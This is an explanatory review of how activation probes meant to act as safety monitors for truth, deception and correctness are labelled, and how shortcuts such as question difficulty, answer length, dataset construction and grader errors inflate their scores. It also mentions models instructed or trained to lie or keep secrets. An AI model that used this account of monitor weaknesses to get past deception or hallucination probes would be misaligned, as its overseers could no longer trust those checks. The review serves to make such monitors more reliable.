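# Outcome-based labels and hidden shortcuts in probe datasets for truth, deception, harm and knowledge

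## How probes work and where their labels come from

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations to detect a property such as truth, deception, harmfulness or knowledge. People who work on AI safety hope to use probes as monitors, because a model's text can mislead and its internal state would provide a second line of evidence. The technique predates their interest in it. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces it to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

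Like any classifier, a probe learns from labelled examples. Researchers have no list of a model's lies or beliefs, so they label each example by something easier to record, such as whether a statement matches an atlas, which instruction the model received, or whether its answer was right. The meaning of a probe's score depends heavily on which of these they use.

### Activations, layers and positions

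A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the account that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give of this process, each layer adds its own contribution to a running total:

h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

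The attention part brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's vector separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

Anyone who trains a probe has to pick a layer and a token position. In models that generate text from left to right, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, read the activation at the punctuation mark that ends a statement, which can carry information about the whole statement. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the last token of a question, before the model has generated any of its answer. Other researchers average activations over all the tokens of a response.

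### Two ways to fit a probe

The commonest probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) sets out the usual training procedure: the language model stays frozen, and only the probe's own parameters change. Training looks for the w and b that minimise the average of

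log(1 + e^(−y·s))

over the examples, where s is the total w·h + b and y is the label, +1 or −1. An example with s = 2 costs 0.13 if its label is +1 and 2.13 if its label is −1. Those two quantities, the score and the label, are all that the formula contains.

The difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, needs no search for the best weights. Researchers average the activations of the positive examples to get μ⁺, average those of the negative examples to get μ⁻, and take the difference as the direction: w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. In the version of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the score of a new activation is

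(h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with μ⁺ = (3, 1) and μ⁻ = (0, −3). Then w = (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (1.5, −1). A new activation (3.5, 0) scores (2×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2, which puts it two units on the positive side. Everything that differs on average between the two groups goes into w, whatever the researcher had in mind when she sorted them.

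### Reading an AUROC

Most studies report how well a probe ranks examples, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, and it is easy to work out by hand. Say a truth probe gives three true statements the scores 2.1, 0.9 and 0.3, and three false statements the scores 1.2, 0.1 and −0.8. There are nine pairs of one true and one false statement. The 2.1 beats all three false statements. The 0.9 beats two of them, and so does the 0.3. That makes 7 wins out of 9, an AUROC of 0.78. (A tie would count as half a win.)

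An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. A value near 0 means the probe separates the classes almost perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order. Flipping the sign of every score in the example changes the AUROC to 2/9, or about 0.22.

AUROC requires no cut-off between "true" and "false", which makes it convenient for comparing probes but also makes them look somewhat better than they would in use. A monitor needs a cut-off, and a good AUROC does not show where to set it. With a cut-off at zero, the probe in the example would classify five of the six statements as true.

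### Where the labels come from

A **content label** depends on what the text says. Marks and Tegmark built statements on the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" and labelled each one true or false. These labels would be the same whichever model read the statements, or if none did. A label that marks a request as harmful because of what it asks for is also a content label.

An **instruction label** depends on what somebody told the model to do. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a design by Zou and colleagues that pairs each true scientific statement with two opposing instructions, one to behave honestly and one to answer untruthfully. The statement's wording stays the same. The instruction serves as the label, and the researcher hopes that the difference it makes to the activations reflects honesty.

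An **outcome label** depends on what the model does in response to the input. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues gave a model trivia questions, stored the activation at the end of each question, let the model answer, and graded the answer against the reference. The same question can therefore be labeled "correct" for one model and "incorrect" for another. Outcomes can also come in degrees. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) sampled 20 answers to each question and recorded the share that matched the truth. Refusal labels are also outcome labels when researchers sort prompts by whether the model refused or complied.

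Real datasets mix these sources. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with a correct answer and an incorrect one, and takes the incorrect answer from the model's own generations where possible. Its labelling is therefore not purely content-based, because the model's behaviour partly determines which false text the probe sees.

In one special case, the label comes directly from the answer token. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses a probe to predict whether the model, under a given instruction, will output "True" or "False", from the activation at the position just before that output. A model chooses its next token by giving every candidate a score, called a logit, and the difference between two candidates' scores is the logit margin. Near the last layer, this margin is close to a linear function of the activation. A linear probe there can therefore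 predict the output by relearning the model's own final step, which requires no representation of truth. This is harmless if the aim is to predict the output, but it is a problem if someone then calls the probe a truth probe.

Contrast pairs can be even simpler. Von Klinski and colleagues describe a probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues that consists of the difference between the activations of "yes" and "no" after the single question "Are you a helpful AI?". The resulting direction includes everything that distinguishes "yes" from "no" in that position.

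In multiple-choice questions, the token is an option letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses separate targets for whether each option is correct and which letter the model will output. If the correct option appears equally often under every letter, the letter alone does not predict correctness.

One exchange can carry several labels that disagree. Suppose a researcher instructs a model to lie and asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model answers "No". The content label is "true", because Sydney is not the capital, but the instruction label is "deceptive". The outcome can be recorded as a correct answer or a failed lie, and the answer token is "No". A deception dataset built from instructions alone would label this honest answer deceptive.

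### Selecting by outcome

The obvious remedy is to discard that example. Which examples enter the dataset then depends on the model's behaviour, regardless of how they are labelled. Readers can easily miss this selection by outcome, because a paper may describe its labels as true/false or honest/deceptive and mention the filter in one sentence.

A common filter keeps only questions that the model gets right. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) generated two responses to each trivia question, one under a prompt that encourages honesty and one under a prompt that encourages lying. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it believed the correct answer. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers from the ordinary assistant and discarded questions where these did not agree with the facts. Such filters make sense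 because a model that does not know the capital of Australia cannot lie about it. But the remaining questions are fairly easy for the model, and results on them may not hold for harder ones.

Researchers may also keep only the cases where the model lied as instructed. This cleans the labels, but it removes the true responses given under a deceptive instruction, on which a probe that tracks the instruction and a probe that tracks falsehood would score differently. Every remaining deceptive instruction is paired with a false answer, so if the honest class contains only true answers, the two probes get identical scores. Filtering only one class can cause a further problem, since the questions on which a model lies successfully may differ from the questions in general.

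### Why researchers use these labels anyway

Researchers label data this way partly because it takes little work. A program can grade short answers against a reference list, and an instruction label takes no extra work, since the researcher wrote the instruction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues drew on 60,000 trivia questions for their main dataset. Collecting activations took most of their roughly 160 hours of computing time on graphics processors, while fitting a probe on 10,000 of them took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. Labelling a dataset of that size by hand is impractical, and for some properties it would not help anyway.

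Nobody can observe a belief or an intention directly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that labeling an example as strategic deception requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, which is difficult at best and may have no determinate answer for current models. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may be trying to make Alice believe something false, or it may have learned a reflex, and the transcript looks the same either way. Role-play raises a similar doubt, since a model that plays a liar on request may only be following the request.

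So researchers infer a model's belief from its behaviour in other contexts. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses a test set of models trained to know the user's gender and keep it secret. A denial counts as a lie if the model shows the knowledge in parallel tests. This is reasonable, but it makes the "belief" in such a dataset another recorded outcome. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already amounts to detecting a lie. The verified examples can therefore only be lies that some method could detect.

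Outcome labels are the right choice for some purposes. For example, a probe meant to flag likely wrong answers, so that a person can handle those questions instead, should be trained on right and wrong answers. Problems arise when researchers conclude that a probe detects knowledge because it predicts correct answers, or that it detects deception because it predicts whether the model was instructed to deceive.

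### Confounds, shortcuts and the central difficulty

A confound is a property that correlates with the label in a dataset but is not the property the probe is named for. If the false statements in a dataset tend to be longer than the true ones, length is a confound. A shortcut is a confound that the probe uses to predict the label. Whether a confound is a shortcut therefore depends on the fitted probe, which may ignore some of the confounds in the dataset.

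Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate shortcut learning with pictures of stars and moons in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are always in the other two corners. A network can therefore sort them by position without using shape at all. The usual check, testing on pictures held back from the same collection, does not expose this because those pictures follow the same pattern. Exposing it requires test pictures in which the shapes appear in different positions.

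The central difficulty for probes is that they are trained to predict the label using any feature that helps. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove under simplifying assumptions that a probe can use confounds even when the intended features alone classify every training example correctly. When a straight boundary can separate the data, logistic regression, if it trains for long enough, approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest examples. If a confound also separates those nearest examples, putting some weight on it widens the margin.

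Four invented examples show how a probe can learn a confound along with truth. Suppose each activation has two numbers, the first for truth and the second for the confound. The true statements are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the false ones are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first number alone sorts all four correctly, with a margin of 1. Equal weight on both numbers also sorts all four correctly, with a margin of about 1.41, the widest possible, so training ends there. If a new true statement has the values (1, −2), the first number alone would still classify it correctly, but the probe adds the two numbers, gets a negative total and classifies the statement as false.

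A difference-of-means probe fitted to the same four examples would have put no weight on the confound, because the second number averages zero in both classes. But it does put weight on a confound whose average differs between the classes, as length does when false statements tend to be longer.

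## Labels from the model's own success, and question difficulty as a shortcut

The simplest outcome label records whether the model got a question right, and researchers use it to train probes for knowledge, confidence and hallucination. A program or a second language model grades each answer against a reference. The model may answer each question once, or several times with some randomness, so that one question can produce both right and wrong answers. The activations used to train the probe may come from the end of the question, from partway through the reasoning or from the finished answer.

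These labels depend on the model's answers, but much of what predicts them is in the questions themselves. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. On questions about things from before its training cutoff (the date at which its training data end), the model got 77% right in history and 27% in cinema. Over all subjects, it got 47.3% right before the cutoff and 19.5% after it. A classifier that detects film questions or the year 2025 can therefore predict many of the mistakes without access to the model. If a dataset mixes an easy collection of questions with a hard one, the source of a question can also predict mistakes. Within any topic, some questions are also harder than others, both for this model and for most others.

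### Comparing answers across questions and within one

Suppose a dataset has 100 easy questions, of which the model answers 90 correctly, and 100 hard ones, of which it answers 10 correctly. A probe gives every answer to an easy question a score of 1 and every answer to a hard question a score of 0. It has no information about the answers themselves. There are 100 correct answers and 100 incorrect ones, which makes 10,000 pairs:

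| Correct answer is to | Incorrect answer is to | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| an easy question | a hard question | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | win |
| an easy question | an easy question | 90 × 10 = 900 | tie |
| a hard question | a hard question | 10 × 90 = 900 | tie |
| a hard question | an easy question | 10 × 10 = 100 | loss |

Each tied pair counts as half, so the probe scores 9,000 out of 10,000, an AUROC of 0.90. A researcher could easily take that figure as evidence that the model represents whether its answer is correct.

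Now suppose she samples several answers to each question and compares a correct answer only with incorrect answers to the same question. The probe gives both answers in a pair the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) states more generally that any score that depends only on the question has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5. The comparison therefore removes the effect of topic, date, source and question length, along with any question-level shortcut she never thought of. It also removes the effect of everything in the activation at the last token of the question, where Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues placed their probe, because that activation is the same whichever answer the model then samples.

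Measuring a question's difficulty from the model's other attempts at it can create an artifact. If 6 of 10 attempts succeed, each correct attempt has 5 successes among the other 9, and each incorrect attempt has 6. The incorrect attempts always score higher, so the within-question AUROC is 0. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* points out that this result comes entirely from leaving each attempt out of its own count.

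An ordinary AUROC pools all the pairs. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) writes it as a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff)

Here N_same and N_diff are the numbers of correct–incorrect pairs from the same question and from different questions, and A_same and A_diff are the AUROCs on each group. On average, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions, so A_same hardly affected the overall AUROC. The logit gap, a certainty score, had an AUROC of 0.801 on different-question pairs, 0.583 on same-question pairs and 0.799 overall. This score comes from the model's output, not from a probe, but the same arithmetic applies to probes. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe ranked ten sampled answers to the same question well above chance, though on every dataset it did worse at this than you would expect from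 its overall AUROC. Counting how often each answer appeared among the ten did about as well as the probe.

The within-question comparison doesn't remove shortcuts that vary between answers to the same question. A wrong answer may be longer, come sooner, contain more hedging or hit the token limit. The comparison also needs a lot of data, since it can use only questions with both right and wrong answers. If a model is right 90% of the time on every question and answers each one four times, only about a third of the questions will have both.

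### A looped model, 48 tokens into its reasoning

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made both comparisons on the same model, Ouro-RLTT. It has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times on each token. The study's main task was synthetic logic, in which the model uses a few facts and rules to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers per question.

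An earlier version of the experiment used the activations from all the text before the line "FINAL ANSWER". In one set of responses, 56% had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe could have been detecting whether a stated answer was correct instead of predicting whether the model would get it right. Kirin therefore read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and kept only the responses that had not yet stated an answer. On a first set of questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token confidence, which is based on the probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote.

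This looks like a large gain, but the baseline contained nothing about difficulty. For a second set of 1,164 questions, all with proofs three or four steps deep, Kirin added six facts about each question: its length, the depth of the proof, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. The results on held-out questions were:

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities | 0.530 |
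| Token log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states (the activations) | 0.683 |
| All of these together | 0.734 |

Adding the hidden states to the baseline gained 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, which counts as unresolved under the plan Kirin fixed in advance. Combining the two inputs did somewhat better than using either alone, so the near-tie between 0.681 and 0.683 does not mean that they hold the same information. The baseline also includes the correct option, which Kirin added because the hidden states already contained it. A real monitor's baseline would be weaker, because nobody knows the correct option for a new question.

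The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Question difficulty cannot explain this result, because both answers in a pair are to the same question.

The timing of the answer might explain this result, though. Across all 237 pairs in the second set, Kirin found that the wrong response usually reached its answer earlier than the correct one. In the 185 pairs where it did, the probe scored the correct response higher 76% of the time. In the other 52 pairs, the rate was 52%, which is about chance. The probe could not detect the timing directly, because all but nine responses reached their answer after the 48 tokens it read. Something in those early tokens correlated with both answering early and being wrong, perhaps a sign of rushed reasoning. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so the finding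 is only exploratory.

Much of the signal is available from the text alone. A simple word-frequency classifier given the prompt and the same 48 tokens got 75% of the held-out pairs right. The probe's result also did not clearly carry over to other settings. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 57% on a sister model, and both intervals include chance. There is good evidence of a signal beyond difficulty on one logic task and one model, but little reason to think that only the activations contain it.

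### When the date gives the answer away

Kirin could hold the question fixed because the model answered each question four times. Kazei's model answered each question once, so the only option is a weaker one, comparing the probe with a classifier given the question.

A common kind of factual benchmark combines famous facts from before the training cutoff with events from after it. The label "correct" then nearly coincides with "before the cutoff", so a probe meant to detect knowledge can score well by detecting recent dates. Kazei built the ConfabQA benchmark to break this link by adding obscure facts from before the cutoff, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor in 1968. The model got 62.2% of the well-known facts right, 33.3% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of those from after the cutoff. Ranking the questions by category alone still predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.68.

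Kazei then trained several prompt-feature baselines. One used the words of the question. Others used properties such as its length, the year it mentioned and its number of capitalised words, and the one with the most information also used its subject and category. The probe predicted correctness with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for the strongest baseline and 70.0% for always guessing "incorrect". The 2.4-point gap between the probe and the strongest baseline is smaller than the variation between test folds. On the obscure questions alone, the best baseline beat the probe, 83.0% to 80.5%.

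Llama 3.2 3B behaved very differently, so we can't conclude from the other models that correctness probes on small models mostly rely on the question. On two public trivia sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, its probe beat the strongest prompt baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the gain remained (20.8 and 17.7 points) after Kazei removed the questions that the model refused to answer. A Llama probe also kept 81% of its margin over majority guessing when Kazei moved it to another dataset without retraining, while the Qwen and Gemma probes lost theirs. Model size does not seem to be the reason, since a larger Qwen model gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the reason is a training stage that taught Llama to refuse questions it would confidently get wrong. Kazei's baselines were fairly simple, so a better text classifier might close some of the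 gap, but probably not all 20 points.

### A label that belongs to the problem

A label meant to describe the model's reasoning can also end up describing the question. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to predict whether a model's correct answer to a maths problem is "robust", meaning it survives changes to the problem such as new wording or an added contradiction. The organisers measured robustness separately for each model, but whenever two of the four open models had a label for the same problem, the labels agreed (20 pairs out of 20).

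So the team trained probes to predict difficulty instead of robustness. They used 497 other problems to train the probes to estimate how long a reference model would reason about each one, then classified the easier problems as robust. This was correct in 28 of 34 labelled cases, compared with 24 for a rule based only on problem length and 18 for a constant guess per model. The sample is tiny, and the team had chosen the direction of the rule (easier means more robust) by looking at the same cases. Still, the probes were not trained on robustness labels, so a probe that was trained on them and did equally well could also have been detecting difficulty.

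The rule failed on a second collection, the MATH dataset, where its AUROC was 0.346, down from 0.883 on the first. In MATH, the harder problems were more robust. Ishraq and colleagues trace most of this reversal to one kind of rewrite. It decided most of the MATH labels, and the organisers had applied it to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest. The relation between difficulty and the label therefore came partly from how people had built each dataset.

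### A rule based on length

Comparing answers to the same question does not control for answer length, which also distorts hallucination benchmarks. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested how far length could replace a probe, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems. The basic probe predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A classifier based on eleven features of the written reasoning reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72 after the team removed the part of its score that length, difficulty, problem source and the form of the answer could predict. Those confounds account for roughly a quarter of the probe's advantage over chance.

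Finding the step where a solution goes wrong was much harder. The team restarted the model from many points in each failed solution and recorded how often it still reached the right answer. They labeled the failing step as the first one where the success rate was 10% or less and stayed that low at every later point they tested. This step usually comes late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model. The team's "length rule" is based on this pattern. It always picks a step at the same fraction of the way through, and that fraction is its only adjustable number.

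On the smaller model, two probes did worse than this length rule in all 20 of their runs. One was trained on final answers and the other on the restart success rates, and each ran with two sets of inputs and five random seeds. The test data for those runs included some solutions from the second probe's training data, which should have helped it. On held-out problems, each probe again did worse than the rule in all 10 of its runs. The rule came within two steps of the target 48% of the time, compared with 30% to 36% for the probes. A third probe, trained to identify the failing step directly, came close, at 46.3% against the rule's 46.9%, but did not beat the rule in any of its 10 runs.

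The activations may still contain the information. Averaging five copies of the third probe beat the length rule by 2.6 points under one of two training set-ups. The labels were noisy because they relied on only a few restarts per step. In about half of the solutions, the activation stored for the last step came from an earlier step.

### When the grader is wrong

All of these labels depend on a grader. Random grading errors mostly pull a probe's AUROC towards 0.5, but errors that follow a pattern can raise it. The grader in the study by Subhnil and colleagues marked some correct answers wrong, for example when the model answered a yes/no question with "true" or "false", or when the reference answer to a true-or-false question was a letter. If a model gets every such question right and the grader marks them all wrong, a probe that recognises this type of question will predict these "failures"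 perfectly. Testing the probe on held-out questions won't reveal the problem, because the same grader labelled them.

Something like this may have happened in one part of that study, which compared problems the model could not solve from any starting point with problems where it went wrong partway. For the larger model, about 20% of the supposed failures were not verified failures. When the team removed the doubtful cases, the strongest baseline without hidden states fell from 0.666 to 0.617, while a classifier using the model's internals fell only from 0.721 to 0.700. Perhaps the baseline had been detecting badly graded questions, though it may also have been detecting some of the unsolvable ones. Correcting the grading errors changed the main correctness probe's AUROC by at most 0.004.

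Kirin found a much worse case in an early GSM8K experiment, which stopped the model after 224 tokens and counted 60.6% of its answers as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the program could read were correct. Out of 2,400 answers, the original procedure had labelled 747 correct ones as wrong, about four in five of its "wrong" labels. A probe trained on those labels would mainly learn to detect long solutions.

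The reference answers can also be wrong. A draft of ConfabQA asked for the half-life of the muon, an unstable particle, but gave its mean lifetime, 2.197 microseconds. The half-life is about 1.52 microseconds, so a model that knew the answer would have been labeled as not knowing it. Kazei also had a stricter model with web search regrade all 784 answers, and the two graders agreed on 87%. Under the stricter labels, the correctness probe's lead over a word-based baseline grew from 6.0 to 9.8 points, so grading errors can hide a signal as well as create one.

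### When difficulty is enough

Defenders of correctness probes can argue that difficulty is not a shortcut. If a model fails on 90% of hard questions, knowing that a question is hard helps predict whether the model will get it right. The within-question test discards that information, along with some real self-knowledge. Whether a model knows the capital of Australia, for example, is the same for every answer to that question, so a test that compares those answers cannot measure it. A within-question AUROC of 0.5 therefore does not show that a model lacks self-knowledge.

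For routing (sending hard questions to a stronger model or a person) and abstention (declining to answer), it does not matter to the user whether the probe detects question difficulty or something deeper. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) describes earlier work that predicts success from the question alone and uses the prediction to decide how much computation to spend. In Kirin's logic task, accepting only the 70% of answers that a probe scored highest gave 92.6% accuracy, compared with 88.4% when the answers were scored using surface features such as length and token confidence.

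How well a probe works depends on which questions the system will face. The probe in the worked example has an AUROC of 0.90 on the mixed set, but on the hard questions alone its AUROC falls to 0.5 because it gives every answer the same score. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong also may not help to fix it. Luo and colleagues used a probe to decide when a model should stop and ask for help, and found that the interruptions were as likely to ruin a correct solution as to fix a wrong one. When Kirin used a probe to give harder questions more loops, the model did no better than with loops assigned at random.

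Claims that a model has self-knowledge need more evidence, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and the difficulty is often visible in the text. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) distinguishes a model's awareness of the question from its awareness of itself, and argues that earlier work overstated self-awareness by counting awareness of the question towards it. For instance, a model may need only reading comprehension to recognise that a question has no answer.

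One way to separate self-knowledge from question difficulty is to test whether a model predicts its own successes better than another model does. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B in this way and found no advantage for self-prediction. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Qwen might have known more of the answers, so the experimenters repeated the test without showing the answers, and again found little sign that models have private knowledge of their own correctness. These tests measure what models can predict, which may not include everything their activations contain. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares a probe on the model's own activations with predictors built from other models and from the text. The informative questions are those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because on the rest a good estimate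 of general difficulty predicts both models' correctness equally well.

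## Answer length, wording and benchmark construction

In many hallucination datasets, the wrong answers are longer than the right ones, use different wording or come from a different writer. A probe that reads an answer's activations can use any of these differences to separate wrong answers from right ones, even when both answer the same question.

### Answers written to be wrong

*HaluEval* (2023) introduced a widely used benchmark. According to *CHORD* (2026), each item in its question-answering part has a knowledge passage, a question, a right answer and a hallucinated answer. The benchmark's makers instructed ChatGPT to write the hallucinated answers, which they thought looked so much like the real ones that somebody might misuse them.

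The hallucinated answers are easy to tell apart from the right ones by length. *Chainpoll* (2023) found that the hallucinated answers averaged 66 characters and the right ones 14. About 90% of the right answers had fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the hallucinated ones. From these figures, a detector that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would catch 95% of the hallucinations and wrongly flag about 10% of the right answers, for an AUROC of about 0.925 (the mean of 0.95 and 0.90). *Chainpoll* points out that a detector like this would be no use on hallucinations that arise naturally.

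Researchers still report near-perfect scores on this benchmark. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.98 on two models for a detector that reads activations. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) gave three models the knowledge passage, the question and one of the two supplied answers, then trained probes on the activation at the answer's last token. With 400 items, linear probes at the best layer reached at least 0.997 on all three models.

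Aiersilan compared the probes with methods that sample new answers and measure how much they agree. Those methods scored about 0.5, but, as Aiersilan acknowledges, they don't use the supplied answer, so they could hardly have scored higher. The comparison includes no classifier based on length or wording. A measure of how widely attention spreads in the model's first layer reached 0.866 to 0.941, which also suggests a surface difference. Aiersilan attributes this result to attention concentrating on the evidence when the passage supports the answer. But the first layer has done very little processing, and answer length may be a simpler explanation.

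### The PARALLAX evaluation

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested how much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from how researchers build benchmarks. They evaluated 22 detection methods across 12 models and 6 corpora, but not in every combination. They ran all 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B. They tested the other eleven models, which have 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, with four methods on two of the corpora.

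Some of the methods are trained probes, while others need no labels and measure, for example, how much the activations vary between repeated answers or what probability the model gives its own words. The two probes that matter most here are SAPLMA and DRIFT. SAPLMA, from 2023, is a logistic regression on the last token's activation at one layer. DRIFT, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduce, averages the activations over the response at each of four upper layers. It then takes the difference between every pair of layers, adds two summary numbers for each pair, and fits a logistic regression to the resulting 49,164 numbers.

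In four of the corpora, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer, each labeled as such, so a detector only has to check which one the response repeats. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call these corpora teacher-forced and the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, live. The live corpora have no answer in the prompt.

This leak comes from how researchers assemble the prompt and is separate from the difference in length. The same HaluEval items can be used without it, as in *CHORD*, which never shows the model the hallucinated answer. Aiersilan showed only one answer at a time, so the 0.997 result cannot come from a marked answer in the prompt, though it can still come from length and wording.

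To measure how much the text gives away, Hussain and Kantarcioglu use a similarity score that needs no access to the model:

s = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer))

Here tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts that gives rare words more weight. The cosine is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. The AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B were:

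| Corpus | Answers in prompt | Text similarity | DRIFT | SAPLMA | Range over all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | yes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.43–1.00 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | yes | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.45–1.00 |
| Legal (court cases) | yes | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.44–0.97 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | yes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.27–0.87 |
| RAGTruth (answers from retrieved text) | no | – | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.39–0.78 |
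| HaluBench (several domains) | no | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.31–0.97 |

### A similarity score for pairs

The formula gives one score for each pair of answers, but an AUROC needs a score for each example. Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not say how they get these individual scores. They cannot have given both answers their pair's score, because the right and hallucinated answers would then have identical sets of scores and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. They may have compared each answer with the reference, but then every right answer would match perfectly, and the high AUROC would come from using the correct answers to compute the scores.

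According to *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024), each HaluBench entry has a single answer labeled PASS or FAIL, so there is no pair to compare. Yet the paper's results list a similarity AUROC of 0.77 for HaluBench, while one of its diagrams shows about 0.50.

The 0.98 is therefore hard to interpret. The length figures in *Chainpoll* independently show that the text of HaluEval reveals the label. This claim is much less well established for the medical and legal corpora, where it depends on the similarity score alone.

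Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report that text similarity explains 81% of the variance in the methods' AUROCs on the teacher-forced corpora. This can't be true of the full set of results, because text similarity has only one value per corpus and most of the variance is between methods on the same corpus. On HaluEval alone, the methods' AUROCs range from 0.43 to 1.00.

### What remains without the answers in the prompt

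On HaluEval, two methods reached an AUROC of 1.00 and DRIFT reached 0.96. DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62 when Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran it on answers that the model generated itself. They attribute the drop to the artifact, which probably explains much of it. But the change also replaced ChatGPT's invented answers with the model's own mistakes, which may be harder to detect.

SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval with the answers in the prompt, whereas Aiersilan's probes, which follow the same design, scored at least 0.997. The models and prompts differed, but the gap is very large for a benchmark that can be nearly solved using length alone. DRIFT's HaluEval scores are also inconsistent within the paper: 0.96 in the main results, 0.91 in the verification checks and 0.64 in the transfer results for training and testing on the same corpus.

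The paper's most pessimistic claim is about RAGTruth, a set of model-written answers based on retrieved passages, in which human annotators marked the unsupported parts. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, and treat this as the limit of what activations can show once the artifact is gone. But in their own results, a method based on the variance of activations scores 0.78 and a probe called PRISM scores 0.39, both outside that range.

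Other researchers have done far better on RAGTruth. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, reached 0.879 to 0.894 with logistic regression, and they list earlier methods at 0.80 to 0.86, including SAPLMA at 0.803. Training set size is probably part of the reason, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400 responses and Rathmayr and colleagues on 15,090. A probe that fits thousands of parameters to 400 examples can easily miss a real signal, so the near-chance results on RAGTruth are weak evidence about what activations contain.

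On HaluBench, the supervised probes still performed well. DRIFT reached 0.915 (95% interval 0.889 to 0.938) and SAPLMA 0.911, and both averaged 0.879 across the twelve models. If the text-similarity score of 0.77 is right, the probes scored about 0.14 higher. This is evidence of a signal beyond word similarity, but word similarity is a narrow test. It cannot show, for example, whether the wrong answers are longer or more common in one domain.

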